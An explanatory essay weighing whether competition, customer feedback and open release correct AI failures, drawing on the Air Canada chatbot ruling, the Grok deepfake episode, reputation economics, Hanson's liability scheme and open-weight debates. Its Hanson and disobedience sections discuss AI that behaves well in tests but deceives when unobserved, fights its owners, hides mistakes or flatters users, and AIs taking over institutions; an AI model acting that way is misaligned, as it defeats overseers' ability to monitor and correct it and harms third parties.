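# Do competition, open release and market feedback correct AI safety failures without deliberate institutions?

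## What it would take for AI failures to correct themselves

AI systems give wrong answers and carry out requests they should refuse, and some have dangerous abilities that their developers missed in testing. Governments have begun to write rules to address these failures. Some economists, investors and developers doubt that most such rules are necessary, because they expect rival firms, customers and outside programmers to find and fix the faults in the ordinary course of business. Others think markets fix only some kinds of fault, and only under rules that someone has to make and enforce.

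In this debate, self-correction means detecting and repairing failures through ordinary buying, selling, competing and sharing, without an institution responsible for doing so. How likely that is depends a good deal on who the failure harms.

### A wrong answer and an unwanted picture

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of who pays for safety when one company builds an AI model and others sell services on top of it. The paper sets up the model with roughly the following example. Several travel agencies compete for the same customers, and each runs a chatbot on a language model rented from an outside provider. A customer asks a chatbot on what terms she can cancel a booking, and it gives her incorrect legal advice.

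Something close to this happened at Air Canada. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, sets out the facts. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's own web page ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and then spent months writing emails. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund, and fifteen months after the booking the tribunal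 ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

The customer noticed this failure because the airline's staff contradicted its chatbot. The customer lost money, and later the airline did too. The airline could fix the fault by correcting its own website.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. Nobody has confirmed how many of the images were illegal.

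Some of the people in such pictures had never used the product. SFist's *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Was Used to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) describes a class action by three Tennessee teenagers. They allege that an acquaintance took their yearbook and social media photographs and made sexual images and videos of them and at least 18 others. They say the acquaintance never opened Grok, but used another company's unnamed app that ran on it. The images then circulated on Discord and Telegram. One of the girls received a link to a server of similar pictures and recognised many of the faces from her school.

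Here the customer had no complaint, because the product did what they asked. The girls, who had no subscription to cancel, bore the harm. xAI and the maker of the app could each have blocked the images, but neither lost a sale by not doing so.

### The four conditions

A failure corrects itself only if somebody notices it, somebody can trace it to its source, it hurts whoever can fix it, and there is still time for a fix to help.

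Noticing failures is harder than the Air Canada case suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Someone who gets kind but mistaken advice about a symptom may never connect it with what happens afterwards. Developers also know things about their models that they do not publish, so buyers cannot react to faults that only the developer has seen.

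A harmful image can be easy to trace to the AI system that made it. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the lawsuit of a South Carolina woman who put a clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a bikini. Tracing was harder in a Tennessee case, where the picture was made through a separate company's app. The plaintiffs say that xAI licensed its technology to that company to distance itself from liability. Bengio and colleagues find the same difficulty across the industry, where model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility for what AI systems produce.

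Even when people know which system caused a failure, its owner may not fix it. According to the South Carolina plaintiff, X refused to remove her picture, which stayed up for three days. For a failure to correct itself, someone who can fix it must lose something by leaving it alone, though the loss can be indirect. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies bear all the costs of accidents and the AI provider bears none. The provider still has a reason to improve its AI, because agencies will pay a higher fee for one that causes them less embarrassment. But because the two sides bargain over the fee, the provider collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may do too little. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

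No such chain of fees linked the Tennessee teenagers to xAI, and the firm's sales did not visibly suffer. Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14 per cent in December 2025 to 17.8 per cent in January 2026, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia cited in CNA's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that daily downloads of the app rose from around 500,000 to nearly 1 million as the news broke. CNA quotes an analyst who attributed the growth mainly to promotion on X, so the scandal may not have caused it. But if customers did leave in disgust, new ones more than replaced them.

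Correction also has to come in time. Air Canada could fix its chatbot before another bereaved customer used it, and money could make up for what Moffatt had lost. But nobody can recall a picture once it has passed through a chat server. Virginia's attorney general alleges that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's study were still publicly accessible on X at least a week after the researchers had identified them.

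A failure at any one step can remove a firm's financial incentive to repair a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault does 1,000 dollars of harm each time it occurs. Victims notice it half the time and trace half of the cases they notice, and the firm bears half of the harm in those cases. The firm then expects to lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 125 dollars per occurrence. It will pay for a repair that costs 100 dollars per occurrence prevented but not one that costs 300, even though the 300-dollar repair would leave people 700 dollars better off overall. If any of the three fractions is zero, so is the expected loss. Timing also matters, because a repair prevents only future harm. If a fault does nearly all its damage in the first week, the firm has little to gain from repairing it in the second. Some firms will repair faults that cost them nothing, out of conscience or because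 their staff insist, but market incentives don't ensure this.

### Four terms

Economists call the teenagers' injury an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. The app's maker and its user both got what they wanted, and the price didn't reflect the harm to the girls. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues cite non-consensual intimate imagery as a typical market failure.

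Much safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. Researchers have shown, for instance, that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. A developer that pays to work out how to do this well and then publishes the method also makes its rivals' models safer. Firms therefore have some financial reason to wait for another to publish first.

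Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the usual way to make whoever could have prevented an externality bear its cost. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, run and alter. This makes faults easier to notice, because outsiders can examine the model directly, but harder to repair. If the developer of an open image generator finds that it turns family photographs into nudes and releases a corrected version, the copies people have already downloaded stay the same. By contrast, xAI could at least restrict Grok on its own servers.

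### From contract law to licensing

A deliberate institution is a rule or body that people set up to prevent or repair harm, such as a liability law, an inspector, a compulsory audit or a duty to disclose. A firm's own testing team counts as part of the market, since the firm hires it for commercial reasons and can dismiss it for them too. Voluntary codes don't fit neatly into either category. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such initiatives remain voluntary.

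Institutions range from light to heavy. The general law of property and contract is at the light end. It settles who owns what and makes promises binding, and it was not written with AI in mind. In July 2026, xAI relied on its terms of service to sue a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. This was the company's first suit against a user, and Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was then facing other suits that blamed the company instead. But a contract binds only its parties, and the Tennessee teenagers had no agreement with xAI to enforce.

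Courts that award damages can reach further, because even a stranger to the company can sue for negligence. The South Carolina woman's class action against xAI pleads eleven separate grounds, including product liability and public nuisance. But plaintiffs have a good deal to prove. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. Liability therefore helps meet the condition about cost but depends heavily on the one about tracing. It also requires a court that ordinary people can afford. Moffatt had no lawyer and paid 125 dollars in fees to recover 650.88 dollars in damages, before a tribunal required by statute to work quickly and economically. If Moffatt had needed a lawyer, the claim would hardly have been worth bringing.

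Standards bodies write common tests, and compulsory audits make firms let outsiders apply them, so people can notice a failure before it harms anyone. Disclosure requirements serve a similar purpose. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53 both require developers of advanced models to share some information about how they manage risk. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess in detail how such laws affect outcomes.

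Licensing is the strictest of these because a firm may not sell its product until an authority has approved it, as with new medicines. The EU's ban on AI "nudification", which began to apply on 2 December 2026, requires no advance approval. It covers systems whose purpose is to make such images and, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* explains, systems that firms put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Firms that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

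Many people who trust markets accept the lighter half of this range. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman wanted government to define property rights, enforce contracts and settle disputes about the rules, and he used stream pollution as an example of voluntary exchange breaking down. But he opposed licensing doctors. Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state, argued in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that pollution victims should be able to sue polluters. For AI, the disagreement is mostly about what, if anything, to add to contracts and damages.

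### Three claims

Someone who says the market will correct AI failures may mean that correction happens at all, that it happens fast enough, or that it works better than the institutions actually available. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Companies do sometimes correct failures. Air Canada noted its chatbot's error a year before any tribunal ruled. xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users on 8 January 2026 and announced further restrictions mid-month. It is hard to tell how much the market contributed, because Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok and California opened an investigation in the same period. It is also disputed whether the paywall was a fix. Virginia's complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, alleges that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".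 The developer maintains that it tightened protections promptly once it learned of the misuse.

How fast correction needs to be depends on how quickly the harm accumulates. A three-month delay was tolerable for a fault that cost one customer a few hundred dollars. But if the campaign group's estimate is right, Grok posted about 190 sexualised images a minute for eleven days. Reuters found in February that it would still make them when users said the person in the photograph had not consented.

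The last claim needs a comparison with real institutions. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that his colleagues compared actual markets with ideal governments, and the Grok case partly supports his complaint. The EU already had its Digital Services Act, which includes a framework for systemic risks on platforms, when the images appeared. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it has. The ban on nudification took effect eleven months after the worst of the episode, and Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November. The lawsuits and the threat of fines were slow, but they gave xAI a financial reason to care about people who were not its customers, which its growing user base had not given it. A defender of markets can accept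 all this, including that correction came too late for the people in the pictures, and still ask the critic to show that a regulator with its actual staff and powers would have acted sooner.

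## The case for self-correction through competition, customers and open release

Defenders of markets usually begin by doubting that a regulator would have known what to do, and therefore that it would have acted sooner than buyers and sellers. Many take this doubt about regulators' knowledge from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, especially his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

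### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority decides what a whole economy will make. He said no planner could have full information about people's wants and the available resources. Many economists had taken that information as given and treated planning as a problem of calculating the best use of resources. Hayek replied that it is scattered among people who each hold a small and often contradictory part of it, like the shipper who makes his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office can't get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

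That man still needs some information about the wider economy, and Hayek thought prices gave him enough. Suppose a source of tin is lost, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, so users economise and some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Other people look for new supplies. Hardly anyone involved knows, or needs to know, why tin is scarce.

The argument applies fairly well to faulty software. A travel agent whose chatbot keeps misquoting one airline's refund terms will hear about it from angry customers within days. She can pay less for the chatbot or rent another without understanding language models, and the provider can see that travel agents are leaving without knowing anything about refunds. No public body could list all such faults in advance. AI companies have also taken up the essay. DBx (2026), writing on the economics blog Café Hayek, quotes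 the developer Thinking Machines, which cited Hayek to argue that gathering knowledge for one centralised intelligence has the same problem as central planning.

The MIT economist Acemoglu (2023) observes that for decades people used Hayek's arguments to reject all regulation, including rules about releasing new products. Hayek's essay gives that position less support than they claimed. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, though he thought choosing them was hard and that such knowledge was a small part of what an economy needs. Whether a model could help someone culture a dangerous virus is a scientific question. A few virologists with a test laboratory might find the answer, but a million customers will never find it by using the model to write emails.

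Hayek also knew that prices leave out externalities. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that the price mechanism can't deal with the smoke and noise of factories, and that the state could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without damaging competition.

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His firm promoted a recorded conversation about it, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), as an explanation of why the future of AI "should be decided by the free market". In October he published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Ovid, a programmer who wrote a hostile commentary on the manifesto, quotes its claim that Hayek's knowledge problem overwhelms any centralised economic system. Andreessen also argues in the manifesto that markets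 discipline sellers, because a seller that loses its buyers has to change or close, whereas a monopoly can ignore complaints.

Andreessen's June essay argues that existing law already forbids most of the bad things people could do with AI, and that the authorities should use AI themselves to catch those who do them. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, similarly argues in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave research and development alone. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objects that Andreessen's view of markets as naturally self-correcting overlooks nonfinancial harms, and points out that early investors in AI like him stand to gain most from it. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but the objection about nonfinancial harms is more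 serious, because the correction he describes starts with buyers refusing a product.

### Hanson on competition and liability

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out in more detail how competition might restrain AI. His Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) responded to a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research. The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the essay "common sense throughout" in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023).

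Hanson expects AI to improve in many small steps, as most technologies have, with several similarly able competitors in each field. Developers test their systems in detail because testing is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their products cause. Customers see how a system behaves every day, and people can test it in unusual situations. If a system turns out to have the wrong values, Hanson says, its makers and their customers bear most of the harm, so both have good reason to keep checking. He compares the worst failures to managers stealing from a company's owners, which hurts the firm but rarely threatens anyone else.

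He accepts that an AI might behave well in tests and deceive people when it can get away with it. But he argues that an employee might do the same, and that employers cope by watching more closely when circumstances change. He also does not think society depends on AIs being kind. In his view, most people obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and any group planning to seize everyone else's property has to worry that it will be the next victim.

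In the Quillette essay, Hanson concedes that competition sometimes leads firms to pollute or to cheat customers in ways they can't see, though he calls such cases rare. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the firm responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. So his case for competition relies on courts and a particular set of laws.

Hanson made those laws more definite in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he wanted a policy that would impose little burden if he was right and help a good deal if he was wrong. He reasoned that for every such catastrophe there should be many near misses, such as an AI trying to hide its plans and failing. If near misses are expensive, developers will work to avoid them,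 which will also make the catastrophe less likely.

Under his proposal, an AI's owner would be strictly liable, which means liable even if it had taken care. It would pay damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole from others, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

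Hanson did not set values for M and F. Suppose M is 1 million dollars and F is 2, and a poorly monitored trading program deceives its owner and takes 10 million dollars from strangers. Three signs are present, so the owner owes (1 + 10) × 2³ = 88 million dollars. With all eight signs, the owner would owe about 2.8 billion. Because M is above zero, a case with five signs and almost no harm would still cost about 32 million. Few start-ups could pay such sums, so Hanson would also require insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and rarely agrees with Hanson, responded that he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide.

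No country has adopted it, and existing law makes it harder to hold developers liable than Hanson assumes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American courts once applied strict liability to badly designed products, but that influential guidance published in 1998 steered judges towards weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. This test is closer to asking whether the maker was careless, which a plaintiff would often struggle to prove when a system's own developers can't fully explain its behaviour.

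AISafety.info, a website whose specialists and volunteers want to prevent AI catastrophes, raises a more basic objection. If a household robot stabs its owner, the family can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand, but not if AIs have taken over the courts and the army. Hanson answers that progress will be gradual and no single system will get far enough ahead to attempt a takeover. AISafety.info replies that even gradual progress might reach a point where many AIs could act together against people. Much of this disagreement is about how far the history of farming and industry is a guide to AI. Hanson's near-miss scheme also assumes that small failures come before large ones and that somebody notices the small ones.

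### Disobedience as a product defect

A simpler version of the argument is that nobody will pay for an AI that disobeys. An AI meant to handle a business's invoices is a bad product if it ignores instructions or pursues some aim of its own, so developers will have to fix it before they can sell it. On this view, alignment, the work of getting an AI to do what people intend, is ordinary engineering that customers will pay for. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, often compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers improved while building better engines.

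The early history of chatbots supports this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, and trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Safety researchers had helped develop the technique. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a version of the method in ChatGPT, so for a time the research that made models better at following instructions also made them much easier to sell.

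But customers reward the obedience they can see, so a model that flatters its user or hides a mistake well can score higher than an honest one. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, warm-sounding models made more errors but kept their good test results. Obedience also doesn't protect third parties. Grok did what its users asked when it edited photographs to undress other people, and a more obedient Grok would have been worse. The argument is strongest when a system's faults bother the customer paying for it.

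### What a reputation is worth

How much customers can restrain a firm depends on what the firm would lose if they left. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explain why firms keep promises about quality when no court will enforce them. A firm that sells at cost has little reason to keep them, because it makes no profit from the customers it would lose. If it charges more than cost, it expects a profit on future sales, which it would lose if customers caught it cheating.

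A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows what this requires. Suppose a firm makes one sale per period at a profit of m, and can save s on a sale by cutting quality. The interest rate is r per period, and if the firm skimps there is a chance d per period that customers notice and leave for good. Losing all future sales costs m per period for ever, which is worth m ÷ r today. The firm therefore gains s by skimping and expects to lose d × m ÷ r. It stays careful if the loss is at least as big as the gain, or

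d × m ≥ r × s.

The condition is the same for a firm that plans to skimp in every period until someone catches it.

Suppose s is 10 dollars, r is 0.1 and m is 4 dollars. The future profits are then worth 40 dollars, and a one-in-four chance of losing them cancels the 10-dollar saving, so d must be at least 0.25. If a price war cuts m to 1 dollar, the future profits are worth only 10 dollars, and the firm stays careful only if d is 1, meaning customers are certain to notice. If m falls below 1 dollar, even certain detection won't keep the firm careful.

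This supports the defenders' case because the firm in the example behaves well without an inspector or a lawsuit, and without customers catching every lapse. Klein and Leffler used the same reasoning to explain why companies spend heavily on logos and shopfronts, which lose their value if the customers leave. Reviewers and independent testers can also raise d, and a bank or hospital that buys AI for thousands of staff can afford to test it thoroughly first. The incentive depends on the margin the firm expects in future, so even a developer that is losing money today may have a valuable reputation to protect.

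The condition also shows that competition can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to be careful. Unhappy customers need rivals to switch to, and without them d would be close to zero however much people complained. But rivals who undercut each other on price also shrink the margin that makes a reputation worth keeping. Short-term pressure weakens the incentive too. If a start-up fears it will soon run out of money and values next year's profit so little that its r is 0.4, a margin of 4 dollars keeps it careful only if detection is certain.

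Rare faults are even harder to correct this way. If customers have only a 1 per cent chance per period of noticing a fault, the firm needs a margin of 100 dollars to stay careful. Klein and Leffler also assumed that customers could tell each other about bad quality at no cost, which fits a restaurant better than a chatbot that gives each user a different answer in private. When a fault hurts only people who aren't customers, d is near zero because hardly anyone leaves on their behalf, and no realistic margin would be enough to keep the firm careful.

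The penalty also can't exceed the firm's future profits. If those are worth 40 dollars, the firm can lose at most 40 dollars, whether its product does 50 dollars' worth of harm or 50,000. This limit hardly matters for Air Canada's chatbot, but if a failure could do more harm than the company is worth, reputation gives too little protection even if everyone notices.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower prices, and calls this a "race to the top". In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, and some researchers joined the company for that reason. They told the other laboratories why they had turned them down, and those laboratories then set up their own interpretability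 teams. Amodei thought it was good that Anthropic lost its advantage, because it then had to find something else to lead on.

Here the pressure comes largely from skilled staff, who know more about safety than customers do and are hard to replace. A published safety practice may also give buyers something to compare, which raises d in the reputation condition.

Amodei's other example is the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This looks like imitation, but Britain had also asked the leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so it is hard to say how much the rivalry achieved alone. A company also gives up less by copying a document or a small research team than by holding back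 a profitable product. Anthropic doesn't claim that the race is enough, and in September 2025 it endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53.

### The case for open release

Advocates of open release want many more people to be able to examine and repair AI than its developers employ. Their best-known argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, whose book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) describes how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Raymond wrote: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people with different skills and habits use a program, almost any fault will be obvious to one of them. A user who has only the finished program can report that it crashed, but one who also has the source code, the text that programmers write, can often identify the line that caused the crash. Raymond added that one person usually finds a problem and another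 understands it, so a project gains from having many people do both.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open release in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future". The letter distinguishes unintentional harms, such as bad medical advice, from intentional ones, in which someone sets out to do damage. He argued that open models would be safer against unintentional harm because so many people could inspect them, and he relied on a balance of power to address intentional harm. He also said that Meta, unlike some of its rivals, doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little.

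People often treat three claims about openness as one, though each needs its own defence. The claims are that more people will look for faults, that there will be no single point of failure, and that well-meaning people will be able to restrain dangerous ones.

Open release can help outsiders notice failures. Researchers who have a model's weights on their own machine can test it as often as they like without fear that the developer will close their account. They can also study its internal workings and measure how easily retraining removes its safeguards. This is an advantage over a closed model, which outsiders can usually reach only by sending it requests. But the comparison with Linux is loose. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) notes that open-weight models differ from truly open-source software. The weights are billions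 of numbers, and users can seldom trace a fault to a particular line. A user who finds that a model recommends a dangerous dose may not be able to tell which part of its training was responsible, since developers rarely publish the training data. After users find a fault, someone still has to repair it and everyone else has to install the repair.

The claim about single points of failure concerns dependence on one supplier. If a hospital's software runs on one company's closed model, it stops working when that company has an outage, goes bankrupt or changes its terms. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can carry on. Having several models also helps if one has a hidden flaw, but only if the others don't share it. Suppose any one model has a 10 per cent chance of being misled by a given question. If three hospitals use models that fail independently, the chance that all three are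 misled is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use copies of the same open model, the chance is one in ten. An excellent free model may attract so many users that its flaws become a new kind of single point of failure.

The claim about power is the most ambitious, and Zuckerberg now stresses it. In 2024 he argued that wide access would let larger actors check smaller bad ones, much as Meta uses its own AI against scammers with weaker systems. He sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In August 2026 Meta published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read it as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. They quote his remark that it "seems inherently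 problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path.

LeCun told *Time* in February 2024 that if someone built a harmful AI, smarter and better-intentioned AIs would take it down, just as police forces and armies deal with dangerous people.

The argument is a serious reply to those who want a few licensed laboratories to control advanced AI. Whoever controls those laboratories could abuse that power, a government as easily as a company, and outsiders might be unable to object. But Zuckerberg's 2024 text attributes safety to large actors being stronger than small ones, whereas his 2026 text attributes it mainly to no actor being too strong. The two positions are compatible only if well-meaning actors are many and well equipped, and dangerous ones are few and weak.

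People also have to be able to defend themselves in time, which depends heavily on the kind of harm. A bank can use AI to find and fix a flaw in its software before a thief exploits it. If someone releases a new virus, other people's AIs may help design a vaccine, but factories still have to make it and nurses have to give it. LeCun's comparison with the police also points to a deliberate institution. Spreading AI widely gives the police better tools, but not the public funds and legal powers they depend on.

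Meta plans some internal oversight in addition to relying on a balance of power. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it opened the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. The arrangement is voluntary, but in proposing it Meta accepts that some safety decisions have to come before release, when outsiders cannot yet examine the model. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 moratorium petition, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to facilitate a pause on advanced AI.

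### Permissionless innovation

People who expect markets to miss some failures may still want governments to wait before intervening. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defends this approach in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book first published in 2014. He thinks that a society which plans around worst-case scenarios will never discover the greatest benefits of new technologies. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with most problems as they appear, through tools such as liability and consumer protection law. In his view, anyone who wants to stop an invention in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

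Part of his reasoning resembles Hayek's. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a technology will prove dangerous, and people find out by trying them. A law written early will contain its drafters' mistakes, and laws are hard to change. In 2023, for example, an American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, on the theory that larger training runs produce more dangerous models. A year later, much of the improvement in OpenAI's o1 model came from computing for longer on each answer, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure. The EU's AI Act uses a similar threshold of 10^25 operations, though the European Commission can revise it without new legislation.

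Early rules may also protect established firms. Suppose a licensing law forces each developer to spend 5 million dollars a year on lawyers and testing. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 10 billion dollars a year, but 25 per cent for a start-up that takes in 20 million. Andreessen expects large companies to welcome such laws. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), meaning a barrier that only firms with many lawyers could get past. He compares these companies to the bootleggers who profited when sincere campaigners won the prohibition of alcohol.

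Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms from the heaviest duties. SB 53, for example, reserves them for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. An economist who relies on reputation to keep AI developers careful also can't treat every loss of competition as a loss of safety, because rules that keep out new firms raise the margins of the old ones, and firms with high margins have more to lose in a scandal. That doesn't justify a cartel, whose customers would have few alternatives if it misbehaved.

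Delaying AI and delaying its regulation can both cause harm. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that a pause on AI which allowed preventable deaths would be "a form of murder", and a medical system that arrives two years late fails the patients who needed it in the meantime. But David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change when it is new and its effects are unknown, and that by the time people know the effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A government that waits to learn more about chatbots in schools can still restrict them later, at some expense. If it waits to learn whether an open-weight model helps people make weapons, and it does, the weights will already be on thousands of private computers.

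## Markets and networks compared to living organisms

Several writers on technology have compared markets and computer networks to living things, usually to argue that governments should leave them alone. A body closes a wound without instruction, and a forest grows back after a fire, so waiting looks less dangerous to someone who thinks of an economy as alive.

### From the rainforest to the techno-capital machine

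Michael Rothschild, a management consultant, made the comparison at book length in *Bionomics* (1990). Reason's *The Capitalist Evolution*, a mostly admiring review, quotes his view that capitalism is "the inevitable, natural state of human economic affairs", so being for or against it is a waste of time. He thought replacing it with socialism would be like replacing the Brazilian rainforest with a zoo. He compared technical knowledge to DNA and said that new industries, like new species, appear in bursts that nobody can predict. He concluded that planning is futile and, according to FEE's *Book Review* (1991), also warned against high taxes on income and profits.

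The economist Paul Krugman attacked bionomics in a *Slate* column, which the movement's newsletter reprinted in full (Vitamin B, *The Power of Ecobabble*, 1997). He noted that one chapter of Rothschild's book credited Japan's success to cooperation between government and business, which conflicts with the idea that an economy should be left alone like a rainforest. He added that people do control ecosystems from above, as they do in agriculture when they wipe out some species and promote others. He suspected that bionomics appealed to free-market conservatives because standard economics defends markets too conditionally for their taste and lists the ways markets fail. Rothschild had also claimed that economists think of the economy as a machine. Hanson (1997), who has far more faith in markets, agreed with Krugman on a mailing list that they do not.

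In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly, then an editor at *Wired* magazine, extended the comparison to networks. He listed nine principles that he found at work in prairies and flamingoes, and saw engineers and managers applying them to computer chips and companies. He expected people and machines to form a "global mind" with "an invisible hand of its own" (quoted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet). His advice was mainly about design. He wanted people to give up some of their control over complex machines, but also to "instill in them guidelines and self-governance", which requires someone to write the guidelines.

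Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes the market economy as an evolving, adaptive system. Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and Fortune quotes his belief that it "spirals continuously upward". According to Fortune, he mentions regulation only once, when he names regulatory capture (the control of a regulator by the firms it is supposed to restrain) as an enemy. Yet the Genetic Literacy Project quotes his call for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". If the machine's growth, unlike a rainforest's, depends on people's choices, they can also choose which technologies to advance.

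Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that influenced the manifesto. Gizmodo describes its central tenet as the idea that capitalism and technology will drive social progress by speeding each other up. Its best-known member posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he co-wrote, appeals to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Left alone, energy spreads out, and living things stay orderly only by taking in concentrated energy and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England has argued that, under some conditions, matter with a steady energy supply tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and disperse more of it. The two e/acc writers infer that the universe favours larger and cleverer civilisations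 that use more energy. They want people to follow this "will of the universe", and they oppose efforts to slow AI down.

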